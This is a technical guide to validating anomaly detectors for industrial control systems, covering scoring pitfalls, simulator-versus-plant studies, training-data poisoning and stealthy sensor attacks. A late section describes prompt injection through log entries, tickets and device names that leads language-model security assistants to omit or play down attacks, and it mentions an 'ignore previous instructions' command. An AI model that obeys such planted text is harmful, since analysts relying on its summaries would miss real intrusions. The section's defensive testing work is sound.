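With point adjustment, the random detector has 120 correct flags and 28 false ones, so it looks almost as good as the prompt detector. The late detector ranks first, although the tank would have overflowed 20 minutes before its alarm.

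Real data give similar results. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) tested a detector that assigned a random number to each moment. Under point adjustment, it scored 0.96 on WADI while flagging only 0.17% of the samples. It beat the best real detector in the study on both SWaT and WADI.

Researchers have proposed stricter rules. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes one that counts an attack as detected only if the tool flags it within a set number of samples from the start. Another requires the tool to flag a minimum share of the attack. The first rule suits a plant with a known process safety time. For the water tank, ten 30-second samples would match the 5-minute limit. This rule can still overstate precision, so the buyer should count false alarms separately, as the specimen requirement does.

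A better score does not help if the supplier runs the test many times and reports the best run. Lyu measured how far this can inflate results, using random detectors on 250 recorded signals. One of the newer scores, affiliation F1, gives credit for flags close to an anomaly. On a single run, a random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's affiliation F1 on 11% of the signals. This share rose to about a quarter with the best of 3 runs and to 98% with the best of 41. For the ordinary AUC, the share rose from 4% to 60%. Scores based on precision and recall were much harder to inflate and reached only 8%. Most of the signals did not come from industrial plants, but the remedy in any setting is for the supplier to run the acceptance test once, with the buyer watching and any random starting value fixed in advance.

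There is little official guidance on validating detection. In *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection*, Anjum (2026) notes that an internet standards group, in the documents it has adopted, tells developers to minimise false positives and false negatives but does not define how to measure them. Anjum's text is a draft proposal, so a buyer still has to write the scoring rule into the contract.

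### The Argonne comparison of a simulator and a real plant

The most useful evidence on how far simulator results carry over to real equipment comes from Blakely at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Blakely ran 11 detectors on two processes. One was a real test loop that circulates hot liquid sodium and has 143 channels (sensor readings and commands). The other was the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant with 53 channels and five main units, including a reactor and a compressor. Downs and Vogel published the model in 1993, and many recent studies still use it, including *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026).

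The detectors belonged to four families:

- **Classical:** PCA; Hotelling's *T*², which measures how far a reading lies from the average relative to the usual spread; isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest; and change-point detection, which looks for sudden changes.
- **Neural:** an autoencoder and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which forecasts the next readings and scores its own error.
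- **Dependency:** two methods that learn which readings normally vary together.
- **Causal:** three methods that try to learn which readings influence which others.

Seven of Blakely's nine imitation attacks could run on the simulator. He scaled each change to the range of the channel it affected, so that the same attack made sense on both processes. All detectors used the same settings on both, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

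The table shows the share of attack samples that the best detector in each family flagged. It covers the severity level at which the attacker understands the physics and keeps readings within their permitted range.

| Attack | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow made to oscillate | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small set-point changes, like an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
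| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Linked readings shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Sensors made less precise and noisier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several thermocouples moved together | not possible | 1.00 | not possible | 0.12 |
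| Sensors pinned to a fixed value | not possible | 1.00 | not possible | 0.10 |

The best classical detector still scored 1.00 on seven of the nine attacks at the plant, but its score on oscillating flow fell from 1.00 in the simulator to 0.06. Blakely has no explanation for the drop. A company that had relied on the simulator would have expected to catch this attack every time.

The neural detectors' rates fell much further, from 0.79 or more on three attacks in the simulator to no more than 0.12 on any attack at the plant. The dependency detectors reached 0.84 or more on five attacks in the simulator, but at the plant they detected only the noisy sensors. The causal detectors kept a rate of 1.00 on the control-loop attack but lost most of their detection on several others. They monitored at most 30 channels, because learning causes among all 143 would have taken too much computing time,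 so they may have missed an attack only because those channels did not include the affected sensor.

Replayed data escaped every detector on both processes. A replay consists of genuine normal readings, and in a steady process, last Tuesday's temperatures look much like today's.

These figures do not describe any single product, because the best classical detector for one attack may not be the best for the next. The classical family also had four detectors to choose from, while the other families had two each after Blakely excluded a causal detector with too few distinct scores. A detector with a low detection rate per sample may still catch an attack. If it flags each sample with a probability of 12%, independently of the others, it has a 72% chance of raising an alarm within five minutes. At 1%, the chance is only 10%. Real flags tend to cluster, so the true chances could be quite different.

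### Why a detector of change misses a frozen sensor

The averages also hide a weakness in change-point detection. It did well on several attacks, but it ranked sensors pinned to a fixed value as slightly less suspicious than healthy ones. Its AUC on that attack was about 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. PCA reached 1.00 on the same attack, and the autoencoder 0.97.

Suppose a healthy temperature sensor reads 50.0, 50.2, 49.9 and 50.1 degrees, so the changes between readings are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.2. An attacker then pins the sensor at 80 degrees. After the initial jump, every change is zero, so a detector that scores only change scores the frozen sensor as less anomalous than a healthy one. A detector that compares levels flags the sensor because 80 degrees is far from its normal readings.

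A constant offset has a similar effect. If the attacker adds 10 degrees to each reading, the changes stay at 0.2, −0.3 and 0.2, so the detector cannot distinguish them from healthy data. Blakely measured an AUC of 0.500 for this attack at the plant.

A company should also test a sensor frozen at an ordinary value, which is harder to detect because the value looks wrong only when compared with other readings. If the sensor normally shows some noise, a simple rule that flags any reading unchanged for, say, ten minutes may catch this more easily than a learned model.

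### Limits of the Argonne study

Nearly all the labelled segments from the sodium loop covered steady operation, so the results apply mainly to plants that rarely change mode. Only one of the two processes was simulated, and the study cannot separate the effect of simulation from the other differences between a chemical plant and a sodium loop.

Blakely made synthetic attacks by writing altered values into old recordings, so the controllers never responded to them. When he changed a valve command, for example, the recorded flow downstream did not change. He does not know whether this made the attacks easier or harder to detect. None of the attacks adapted to the detector, so an attacker who studies the tool could evade it more often.

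The thresholds are a more serious concern for a buyer. Blakely set them on the detectors' training data, and the test periods also lay within the training period. This suited his aim of seeing whether an attack stands out from normal behaviour, but it does not show whether the detector would keep to three false alarms a day in later months. This method may also favour models with many parameters, because they fit their training data more closely, although nobody has measured the effect.

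Other choices may have hurt the neural detectors' performance. Blakely never tuned their settings, and his autoencoder had to compress each moment's readings into just four numbers. A vendor with more time might get better results.

The paper is a preprint and has not yet passed peer review. Blakely discloses that AI models wrote the analysis software and drafted text in every section, though he checked the content and took every number from running the code. The contrasts in the table are large enough to take seriously, but a company should not treat any single rate as a forecast for its own plant.

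### Results from real pilot plants

The independent benchmark *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, June 2026) compared 30 detectors, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from real distillation processes in two pilot-plant scenarios in Munich. Average scores were far below those that researchers usually report for the Tennessee Eastman simulator. No method was consistently best, and the ranking depended on the process and the score used. An earlier summary, *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), adds that PCA often performed as well as more complex models, or better.

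Some of the same researchers had given more definite advice when they had only the simulator. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, concluded that reconstruction-based methods, such as autoencoders, were the best choice. The later results show that this advice was a poor guide to real plants, though it may still hold for the simulator.

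The 2026 benchmark and Blakely both found that simulator scores did not carry over and that PCA remained competitive. Their agreement is more convincing than either result alone because their methods differ so much. The benchmark tested ordinary process faults, while Blakely tested imitation attacks. The benchmark also used F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, so it does not give detection rates at a fixed number of false alarms.

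The two studies seem to disagree about rankings. Blakely found that detectors that did relatively well on the simulator also tended to do well at the plant, although about 22% of pairs of detectors changed order and the statistical support was weak. The ranking changed more between two attacks on the same plant than between the two processes for the same attack. This may explain the disagreement, since each of the Munich processes had its own faults. It also means that a vendor's demonstration with one well-chosen attack is little evidence of how a detector will perform against other attacks.

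More real data are becoming available. *NoBOOM* (2025), a collection of chemical process data, includes labelled records from a running process at BASF. It is a better starting point than a simulator for comparing products, but it cannot replace the buyer's own records.

### Acceptance tests on the plant's own records

The most important rule is to test the model on data from a later period than its training data. A company with 15 months of records could use the first 12 for training, the 13th to set the threshold and the last two for testing. Suppose 0.1% of scores exceed the threshold in the training data, but two months later healthy readings score slightly higher and 1% exceed it. The tool would then raise 29 false alarms a day instead of 3, and only a test on the later period would detect this.

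The supplier should not shuffle the records before dividing them into training and test sets. Neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so the training data would contain close copies of the test data. In Blakely's April 2026 project presentation, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, consecutive 25-minute windows share about 96% of their data. His 50 attack episodes produced 3,500 windows, but he treated only the episodes as independent tests. A supplier who claims thousands of successful detections may likewise have run only a few dozen independent trials.

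The company should also keep records from a further period that the supplier never sees. If the tool fails and the supplier adjusts it using the test results, the test records have in effect become training data, and a second test on them would prove little.

The test period has to include start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and the company should report false alarms separately for each. It should identify these periods from the control-room log, because automatic labels can be unreliable. The April presentation described about 4% of the sodium loop's record as start-up or shutdown transitions, but the later paper used a different labelling method and found none. If the records contain no start-up, the company can wait for one or approve the tool only for the modes it has tested.

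Engineers can test detection by altering copies of the records, as Blakely did. They can easily freeze or replay a level reading, but they need a simulator to reproduce a pump that keeps running after a stop command, because the flow, level and power would all have to change together.

**Comparison with simple methods.** The company should run the plant's existing limit alarms and a PCA detector on the same data, with the same alarm budget. Blakely's limit alarm never raised a false alarm, and it caught 67% and 83% of the pinned-sensor samples at the two higher levels of severity. But it caught almost nothing in most of the attacks, even at the highest level, so limit alarms alone are not enough.

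A neural detector should have to detect every required attack that PCA catches and at least one that PCA misses. Otherwise, the company would be paying for a model that is harder to inspect and may need to be retrained and retested at every site. The supplier must not tune its own product for weeks while leaving PCA at its default settings.

A company could combine PCA, which compares levels, with change-point detection, so that each detects attacks the other misses. Choosing the two detectors with the highest average scores might not achieve this, because both could measure the same thing.

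The two detectors also have to share one alarm budget. If each flags 0.1% of normal samples, together they may raise almost 6 false alarms a day. To keep the total at 3, the company should limit each detector to about 0.05%, and it must then repeat the detection tests at that stricter setting.

No combination of Blakely's detectors would have caught the replay attack. A network detector might catch it, because an attacker who replays readings may have to insert a new device between the PLC and the control room. This is another reason to choose tools that use different kinds of data. The test should include the network traffic that such an attack would produce.

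### Neural detectors in plants that change mode often

Neural detectors are easiest to justify in a plant that seldom runs steadily. PCA works well when the same linear relationships hold all the time. Suppose a plant pumps water into a tank by day and recirculates it by night. Flow through the meter rises with pump power during the day but stays near zero at night, whatever the power. One line cannot fit both modes well, so the engineer has to set a loose threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and that threshold may also let falsified readings through.

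An autoencoder can learn both relationships and the transition between them. Blakely expects neural detectors to outperform the classical ones in plants that often start up, shut down or switch products, but he regards such plants as outside the scope of his results. His data contained almost no transitions, so this expectation is reasonable but untested.

Caution is warranted because transitions are rare even where they matter, and a model that has learned one operating mode may fail in another. A plant that restarts once a month gives the model only 12 examples a year. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a version of the Tennessee Eastman process with several operating modes and notes that a detector trained in one should ideally work in the others, but may not.

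A fair comparison for the neural detector would be a separate PCA model for each mode, with the PLC indicating the active mode. These models are simple and easy to inspect, but someone has to define every mode, and the models for the old and new modes may both fit poorly during a transition. The company can test both approaches on the last few transitions in its records, counting false alarms and missed attacks only within those periods. If the neural detector is clearly better there, its extra cost may be justified.

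### Simulator and hardware in the loop

In a simulator, unlike in a recording, the controllers respond to an attack. If an engineer freezes the simulated tank's level reading at 60%, the controller keeps the pump running, the actual level rises, and the power and flow change with it. The tool then has to find the attack among consistent readings, as it would in the plant. Blakely could have run the Tennessee Eastman simulator this way but did not.

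The company should use this stage to test attacks that would be dangerous in reality, such as overfilling a tank or pumping against a closed valve. It should not use the results to estimate false alarms because, as Hartung and colleagues explain, simulators fail to capture the noise, complexity and irregular faults of real plants.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real controllers, such as PLCs, to a simulated process. The PLC receives simulated sensor signals and sends real commands, but no physical equipment moves. Engineers can add the tool with its intended network settings and check whether messages still arrive on time. They should also overload the tool, restart it and cut its power while the PLC is working. CISA notes that virtual controllers (software copies of PLCs) can speed up testing where physical effects do not matter.

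This stage is particularly important for a tool that can block commands. In the earlier example, operators send an urgent command only twice a year, so recordings contain very few examples. On a test bench, the team can send every emergency command hundreds of times, in different modes and during simulated attacks. If the tool wrongly blocks even one stop command, the team should return it for more work, even if its average error rate is very low.

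The test bench should match the plant's firmware, operating system and protocols. If the company relies on the vendor's test instead, CISA advises finding out whether that test depended on particular firmware, operating system or protocol versions. The company also has to protect any plant records it copies to the bench, because CISA warns against exposing production data on test systems.

### Shadow operation

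Shadow operation is the first test of the tool on the plant in its current state. The tool receives live data, preferably through a passive tap, and stores its alarms without sending them to the operators. If the tool can block commands, engineers disconnect or disable that function, and the tool only records what it would have blocked. A setting in the tool's own menu may be too weak a safeguard, because an update could change it.

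An analyst reviews the alarms within a day or so, while operators still remember what they were doing. The analyst sorts each one into a possible attack, an equipment fault, an ordinary but unusual action, or no visible cause. The maintenance team would want to know about a stuck sensor even though it isn't an attack, so the company should decide before the run whether such an alarm counts against the budget. The rule that nobody acts on the output also needs an exception, so that the normal incident procedure applies if the analyst sees signs of a real intrusion.

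CISA gives no fixed duration for production tests. The run should last at least 30 days, to match the period in the specimen requirement, and longer if some operating modes have not occurred by then. A month in summer will not show how the tool responds to frozen pipes, winter demand or a yearly overhaul, so a company that cannot wait a year should repeat the review when those conditions occur.

A quiet month provides almost no evidence about whether the tool can detect attacks. If the plant suffers one attack a year, a 30-day run has about an 8% chance of including one. Engineers can test detection by altering the copy of the data that goes to the tool. For example, they could freeze the tank level in that copy for an hour while the PLC and the operators continue to receive the true reading. They need to make sure that the false value cannot reach the historian or another system. They should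 also run some of these tests at night and without telling the analyst, to find out whether anyone notices.

For a tool meant to block commands, the analyst checks each block the tool records with the operator who sent the command. A three-month run with no wrong blocks would be encouraging, but if there are only two urgent commands a year, the run would include an average of 0.5 urgent commands. Evidence about urgent commands therefore has to come mainly from the test bench. The number of trials needed depends on how much the company intends to rely on the tool.

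### Limited production

In limited production, staff begin to use the tool at one site or on one part of the process. The first site should be one where a mistake does little harm, such as a pumping station with a reliable float switch and a technician on duty. At first, the tool should send alerts to the security analyst only, even if the company hopes to let it act later.

This stage tests the people as well as the software. In shadow operation, the analyst could review alarms the next morning, but now each alarm needs a response within the time the plant allows. For the water tank, the team should rehearse the whole 30-minute sequence with altered data, including the phone call to the control room and the walk to the motor starter.

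Staff may also start to ignore the tool. An analyst who took 20 minutes to check an alarm in the first week may close most alarms within a minute by the sixth, either because they have become easier to judge or because the analyst has stopped checking. A supervisor can find out which by reviewing a few closed alarms. If staff have stopped checking, the company should reduce the number of alarms or change the procedure before it extends the tool to other sites.

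A detector that performs well at one station can still produce too many false alarms across the company, because each station adds its own. The company should therefore add stations in small groups, test each station's model on that station's records before adding it, and stop when the total number of false alarms reaches the alarm budget.

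## Testing resistance to manipulation

A tool can pass every validation stage and still fail against an attacker who knows it is there, because the attacks used in validation, like Blakely's, usually do not adapt to the tool. The company therefore also needs tests in which the attacker changes tactics to evade the tool.

### What the attacker can reach

The test's outcome depends on what the attacker can change, so the company should write down its assumptions about this before the test. A vendor's claim that a product "resists adversarial attacks" means little without them.

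| What the attacker can change | Example at the water works | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | An altered export from the historian | Detection lost for a given share of bad records |
| Live sensor values | A false tank level | The largest physical change the attacker can hide |
| Network traffic | Messages from a compromised engineering laptop | Attacks missed when they use permitted connections |
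| Text the tool reads | A log entry, ticket or device name | How often planted text changes the tool's advice |
| The vendor's update channel | A replaced model file | Whether the company's checks stop the altered file before installation |

If a tool keeps learning from live data, an attacker who controls a sensor can influence both its inputs and its training data.

It is also safest to assume that the attacker knows how the tool works, because they could buy the same product or steal its settings. The testers should therefore receive the manual and the threshold. CISA recommends regular red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and points to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. At a plant, the testers should work on the test bench or a copy of the data, never on the live controls.

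### Contaminated training data

An anomaly detector learns everything in its training records as normal, including any attack. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors using data from SWaT, the Singapore test plant. They assumed an attacker who can change the training records and knows roughly how the company prepares them, but cannot tamper with the live tool or the data used to set its threshold. The same damage can occur by accident if somebody mislabels an attack period or merges the wrong files.

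The researchers tested three kinds of contamination:

- attack records chosen at random and labelled as normal
- attack records that most resemble the average normal reading, also labelled as normal
- random noise added to some of the normal records

The contamination dose ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training record. The table shows each detector's F1 score after clean training and the largest drop in that score across all kinds and doses of contamination. F1 is a poor score for deciding whether to accept a detector, but it is reasonable for comparing one detector before and after contamination on the same test data.

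| Detector | How it scores a reading | F1, clean | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | Spread of the angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated it is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
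| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from groups of similar readings | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the average, ignoring extreme readings | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error in rebuilding from a few directions | 0.813 | 0.045 |
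| Histogram | How rare each value is on its own | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The smallest dose, 1% of randomly chosen attack records, caused most of the drop in F1. The angle-based detector fell from 0.874 to 0.305 and the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848 to 0.335. The LSTM autoencoder had the best clean score but lost half of it at this dose, and larger doses hardly lowered it further. The ordinary autoencoder instead declined gradually, to 0.566 at 10%.

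The way each detector scores a reading explains much of this. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the fifth-closest training reading, so once the record contains five similar attack readings, the next one like them looks normal. PCA summarises the whole record in a few directions, so a small share of bad rows barely changes them.

Attack records that resembled normal readings usually did less harm at low doses, but at 10% they severely affected the three detectors at the top of the table. Noise had little effect, although the researchers tested it at only one strength.

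In a year of training records, 1% is between three and four days. A single hour-long attack is about 0.01%, far below any share tested in the study, so these results do not show that one forgotten attack would ruin a detector. Sensor readings falsified for most of a week are a more realistic concern.

The experiment may also exaggerate some of the losses. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the data at random, so a contaminated training reading and a test reading could come from the same attack, perhaps seconds apart. On the other hand, they set every threshold using clean data with labelled attacks, which a real company would rarely have.

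PCA was stable against contamination that nobody had optimised against it, but Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular. PCA is a good choice against careless record-keeping and crude tampering, but the company must still protect its training data. A buyer can ask the supplier to repeat the 1% test on the plant's own records, using altered copies as the attack data.

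### Checking the training record

CISA advises companies to know where their training data are stored, control that storage themselves, and restrict who can change the data. Four further checks follow from the contamination results.

**Provenance.** The company should record which system supplied the data for each part of the training period, who exported it, and what software processed it afterwards. An engineer can compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, at export and again before training. Matching hashes show that the file has not changed since export, but the historian may already have held false values before then.

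To find false values, the company needs to compare its data with records that did not pass through the control network. If the historian shows 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre throughout March, but the laboratory's hand samples average 0.5 in the second week, the company should leave that week out of the training data until somebody explains the difference. Maintenance records help in the same way. If the historian shows that a pump ran for 40 hours and the mechanical counter on its motor starter shows 60, one of them is wrong. Samples taken daily and counters read weekly will still miss a short falsification.

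A **locked reference dataset** is a fixed set of reviewed normal periods and copies altered to include attacks, kept where neither the supplier nor the tool can change it. Before a new version of the model goes live, an engineer runs it on the set. If the new version misses an attack that the old one caught, contaminated training data are one possible cause. Parts of the set will become outdated as the plant changes, and two people should approve any replacement.

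**Approval before retraining.** A process engineer and a security analyst should approve even routine retraining, after the other three checks. The tool should not retrain itself on whatever data arrive. Until the retraining is approved, the old model may raise more false alarms.

### How much harm an undetected attacker can do

Clean training data do not protect the tool from false readings once it is running. Ozbek and colleagues cite research in which an attacker who controlled only some of the plant's variables could mislead neural detectors. The company therefore needs a way to measure how much damage such an attacker could do.

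*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who has taken over a sensor or actuator and knows the tool's model, statistical test and threshold. This attacker always stays below the threshold, so every tool has a detection rate of 0%. But this requires keeping the readings close to the model's predictions, which limits the damage.

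Their measure plots the greatest physical deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time (such as millimetres of water per minute) on the vertical axis and the average time between false alarms on the horizontal axis. Each threshold gives one point, and a range of thresholds gives a curve. If two tools raise false alarms equally often, the one with the lower curve is better.

### A tank example

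Suppose the tank in the earlier examples, with 300 millimetres left below the overflow, has a base of 50 square metres, so one millimetre of water is 50 litres. Every minute, the tool uses the inflow and outflow meters to predict the change in level. It raises an alarm if the reported change differs from the prediction by more than 2 millimetres.

An attacker who controls only the level reading can hide at most 100 litres of excess inflow a minute, which raises the water by 2 millimetres. The tank has room for another 15,000 litres, so it would take at least 150 minutes to overflow without an alarm. If the attacker froze the reading while the pump raised the water by 10 millimetres a minute, the tool would trigger an alarm within the first minute.

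A lower threshold leaves the attacker less room to act undetected but causes more false alarms. The last column below assumes that the ordinary prediction error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 millimetres and that errors are independent from minute to minute.

| Threshold, mm per minute | Inflow an attacker can hide, litres per minute | Earliest overflow without an alarm | False alarms a day |
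|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 hours | 138 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1.2 |
| 3 | 150 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Almost none |

If the company accepts up to three false alarms a day, it would choose a threshold of 2 millimetres. Choosing 3 would make the analyst's work slightly easier but give the attacker 50% more room to act undetected. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) makes the same point about power grids, where strict limits on false alarms require a high threshold, which helps a stealthy attacker.

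The tool can restrict the attacker further by adding up small errors over time. Engineers call this a stateful test, and one that judges each moment separately a stateless test. Urbina and colleagues use a running total that starts at zero and changes with each reading:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + |*r*| − *δ*)

Here *r* is the latest prediction error and *δ* is an allowance for ordinary error. The tool raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. Over *t* minutes, an attacker can therefore hide errors that total at most *τ* + *δt*. With *δ* at 0.6 millimetres and *τ* at 6, the hidden rise takes at least 490 minutes, or just over eight hours, to reach 300 millimetres.

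With the same independent errors, this test would also raise fewer false alarms than the 2-millimetre stateless test. A flow meter that reads slightly high all day could remove that advantage, because its error would add up too. The company therefore has to run the test on its own normal data and count the false alarms.

### Evidence from a real tank

Urbina and colleagues tried stateless and stateful tests on a tank at SWaT that overflows at 1.1 metres and normally stops filling at 0.8. They ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the stateless test, an attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The stateful test prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

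One false alarm every 170 minutes is more than eight a day from one tank, well over the budget in the specimen requirement. The estimate is also rough, because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. The finding that the stateful test does better is more reliable, since it also did better on data from a large US water utility and in power-grid simulations.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives limits on the deviation an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm, and compares two detectors at the same false-alarm rate. Its examples use rates of 1% to 10%, which would far exceed the alarm budget, so a company would have to repeat the calculation at a much lower rate.

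### Why a detection rate is not enough

A detection rate covers only the attacks chosen for the test, so a buyer who sees a high rate may not learn that other attacks can evade the tool. Urbina and colleagues tested attacks on another stage of SWaT, the one that controls the water's acidity. A simple linear model with a stateful test caught all of their first attacks. When they designed attacks to stay below the detection threshold, a linear model could not keep the pH above 5, the level below which the water damages filters and pipes.

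No detector in the experiment could protect this stage indefinitely, but better models slowed this attack. The best one kept the pH above 5 for just over five minutes, compared with less than three for the others.

The measure gives the company a time limit that it can compare with its other safeguards. In the tank example, suppose an operator reads a gauge on the tank itself every two hours. At the 2-millimetre threshold, an attack that starts just after one reading can hide at most 240 millimetres by the next. This leaves 60 millimetres, or 30 minutes, to stop the pump. With a 3-millimetre threshold, the tank could overflow before the second reading. The company could add this line to the specimen requirement:

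*False level readings shall not hide a rise of more than 240 millimetres in any 120 minutes without an alarm, with the alarm budget unchanged.*

The supplier can calculate the limit directly for a tank, because the physics is simple. For a neural network that reads a hundred channels, testers may have to search for the worst case, and they could miss it. The limit also assumes that the attacker has not falsified the flow meter readings. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can drive the plant into any state while the readings match the model perfectly, so the measure gives no protection.

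### Prompt injection in language-model assistants

A language-model assistant receives its instructions and its data through the same text input. Prompt injection means placing text in the data that the model treats as an instruction or as trusted information. At a plant, an attacker could place this text in a log entry, a maintenance ticket or the name a device reports for itself. Security logs are especially exposed because they record what attackers send, including requests that the system rejected.

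In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text succeeds when the attacker can send traffic to a company's public services but has no password and does not know the assistant's instructions. They tested four kinds of planted text on one small, older model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which had to classify logs, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test included 120 malicious logs. The table shows the average success rate across the four kinds of text.

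| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| Marking fields and filtering suspicious words | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Marking fields and allowing only fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% |

Two of the four kinds almost always failed, so these averages understate the worst cases. The most effective kind succeeded in 96% of summaries without a defence and still in 38% when the model could give only fixed answers. In nearly all of these summaries, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than labelling it harmless, so a company that checks only the labels would miss the manipulation.

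Plain commands to ignore previous instructions never worked in the classification test, so a vendor who demonstrates resistance only to those has shown very little. In 2025, the security firm Check Point found malware containing such a command, aimed at language-model analysers, but the model detected the command and did not follow it. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that less obvious manipulation, using misleading content in malicious files, could still sway frontier models, and that a more careful prompt only about halved the wrong verdicts.

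Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs, and their rates may not hold for a current model or a plant's own data. They also built a simulated analyst from earlier research. In one case, the simulation predicted that plain commands would succeed 92% of the time, but the real model resisted all of them. The company should therefore test the exact model and instructions it will use, and repeat the test when the vendor changes either.

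Such a test could take 120 known malicious alerts, plant harmless text in every field an outsider can write to, and compare the assistant's advice with and without it. Even if the advice never changes, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Separating data from instructions

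Marking log fields as untrusted helps, but the model still reads the text in them. In the summarising test, marking reduced the success rate of the most effective attack only from 96% to 75%. Limiting the model to fixed answers does not solve this either, because the planted text may already have changed how the model interprets the log. In classification, one kind of planted text succeeded 33% of the time with fixed answers, compared with 15% with marking alone.

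Removing the text before the model sees it is more promising. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2026) shows that an attacker can mislead AI agents into damaging the company IT systems they manage, even with no prior knowledge of those systems. Its defence removes untrusted content from the monitoring data. It relies on most such data having a fixed structure and containing little text written by users. The defence reliably blocked the attacks without affecting the agents' normal performance.

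This approach should suit plant data well, because an assistant that explains a pump alarm needs numbers, times and command codes, and the company can replace device names with entries from its own inventory. But the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence, and they worked with IT systems, so a plant needs its own test. The approach also helps less with maintenance tickets, where the free text is often the useful part.

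### Restricting what the assistant may do

If planted text misleads the assistant, the harm depends on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can only read alerts and write advice cannot change a firewall rule, but an attacker may be able to provoke a harmful response from a tool with more authority. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that gives each agent its own identity, limited permissions and an isolated environment. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified result or a logged failure after a limited number of attempts.

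An assistant with restricted permissions can still give bad advice. If it wrongly describes an alert as routine, an analyst may close the alert, so the company should also limit how the assistant can affect decisions. For example, the company could let the assistant raise an alert's priority but never lower it or close the alert. The analyst would then have to check more alerts, so the tool would save less time.

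The company could also require more evidence to close an alert than to keep it open. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built an assistant in which one part proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges both against the evidence. They developed a benchmark of 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack and report that this kind of review can substantially improve how well such assistants sort alerts. But all three parts may read the same planted text, so the company should include such text when it tests this design. Pandey and Bhujang usefully add that the model should recommend doing nothing only if it has explicit supporting evidence that software can check.

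### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the training record | Attacks that the model learns as normal | Short falsifications and errors in the independent records |
| Adding up errors over time | Slow changes to sensor values | An attacker who controls all the related readings |
| A model that links several sensors | False values from one sensor | False values that agree across sensors |
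| An independent sensor | Reliance on a falsified reading | Faults in that sensor, or access to both |
| A physical limit, such as a float switch | The damage itself, whatever the tool reports | Hazards that nobody fitted a limit for |
| Removing untrusted text | Prompt injection through structured data | Tickets and other necessary free text |
| Restricted permissions | Direct action by a misled assistant | Bad advice that a person follows |
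| Signed updates, tested before installation | Altered files from the update channel | A compromised vendor that signs a harmful update |

A physical limit is the strongest defence where the company can fit one. In the tank example, the float switch would stop the pump after any of the sensor attacks, as long as somebody tests it regularly. It would not protect against a slow change in chlorine dosing, so the company would need a separate analyser or hand samples for that.

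Linking several sensors costs less, because the plant already has them. At the US utility, Urbina and colleagues found that a model using two closely related signals limited what an attacker could do undetected more than a model of one signal did, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them. The company should check which sensors share a PLC or a network cable, since an attacker who reaches one may reach the other.

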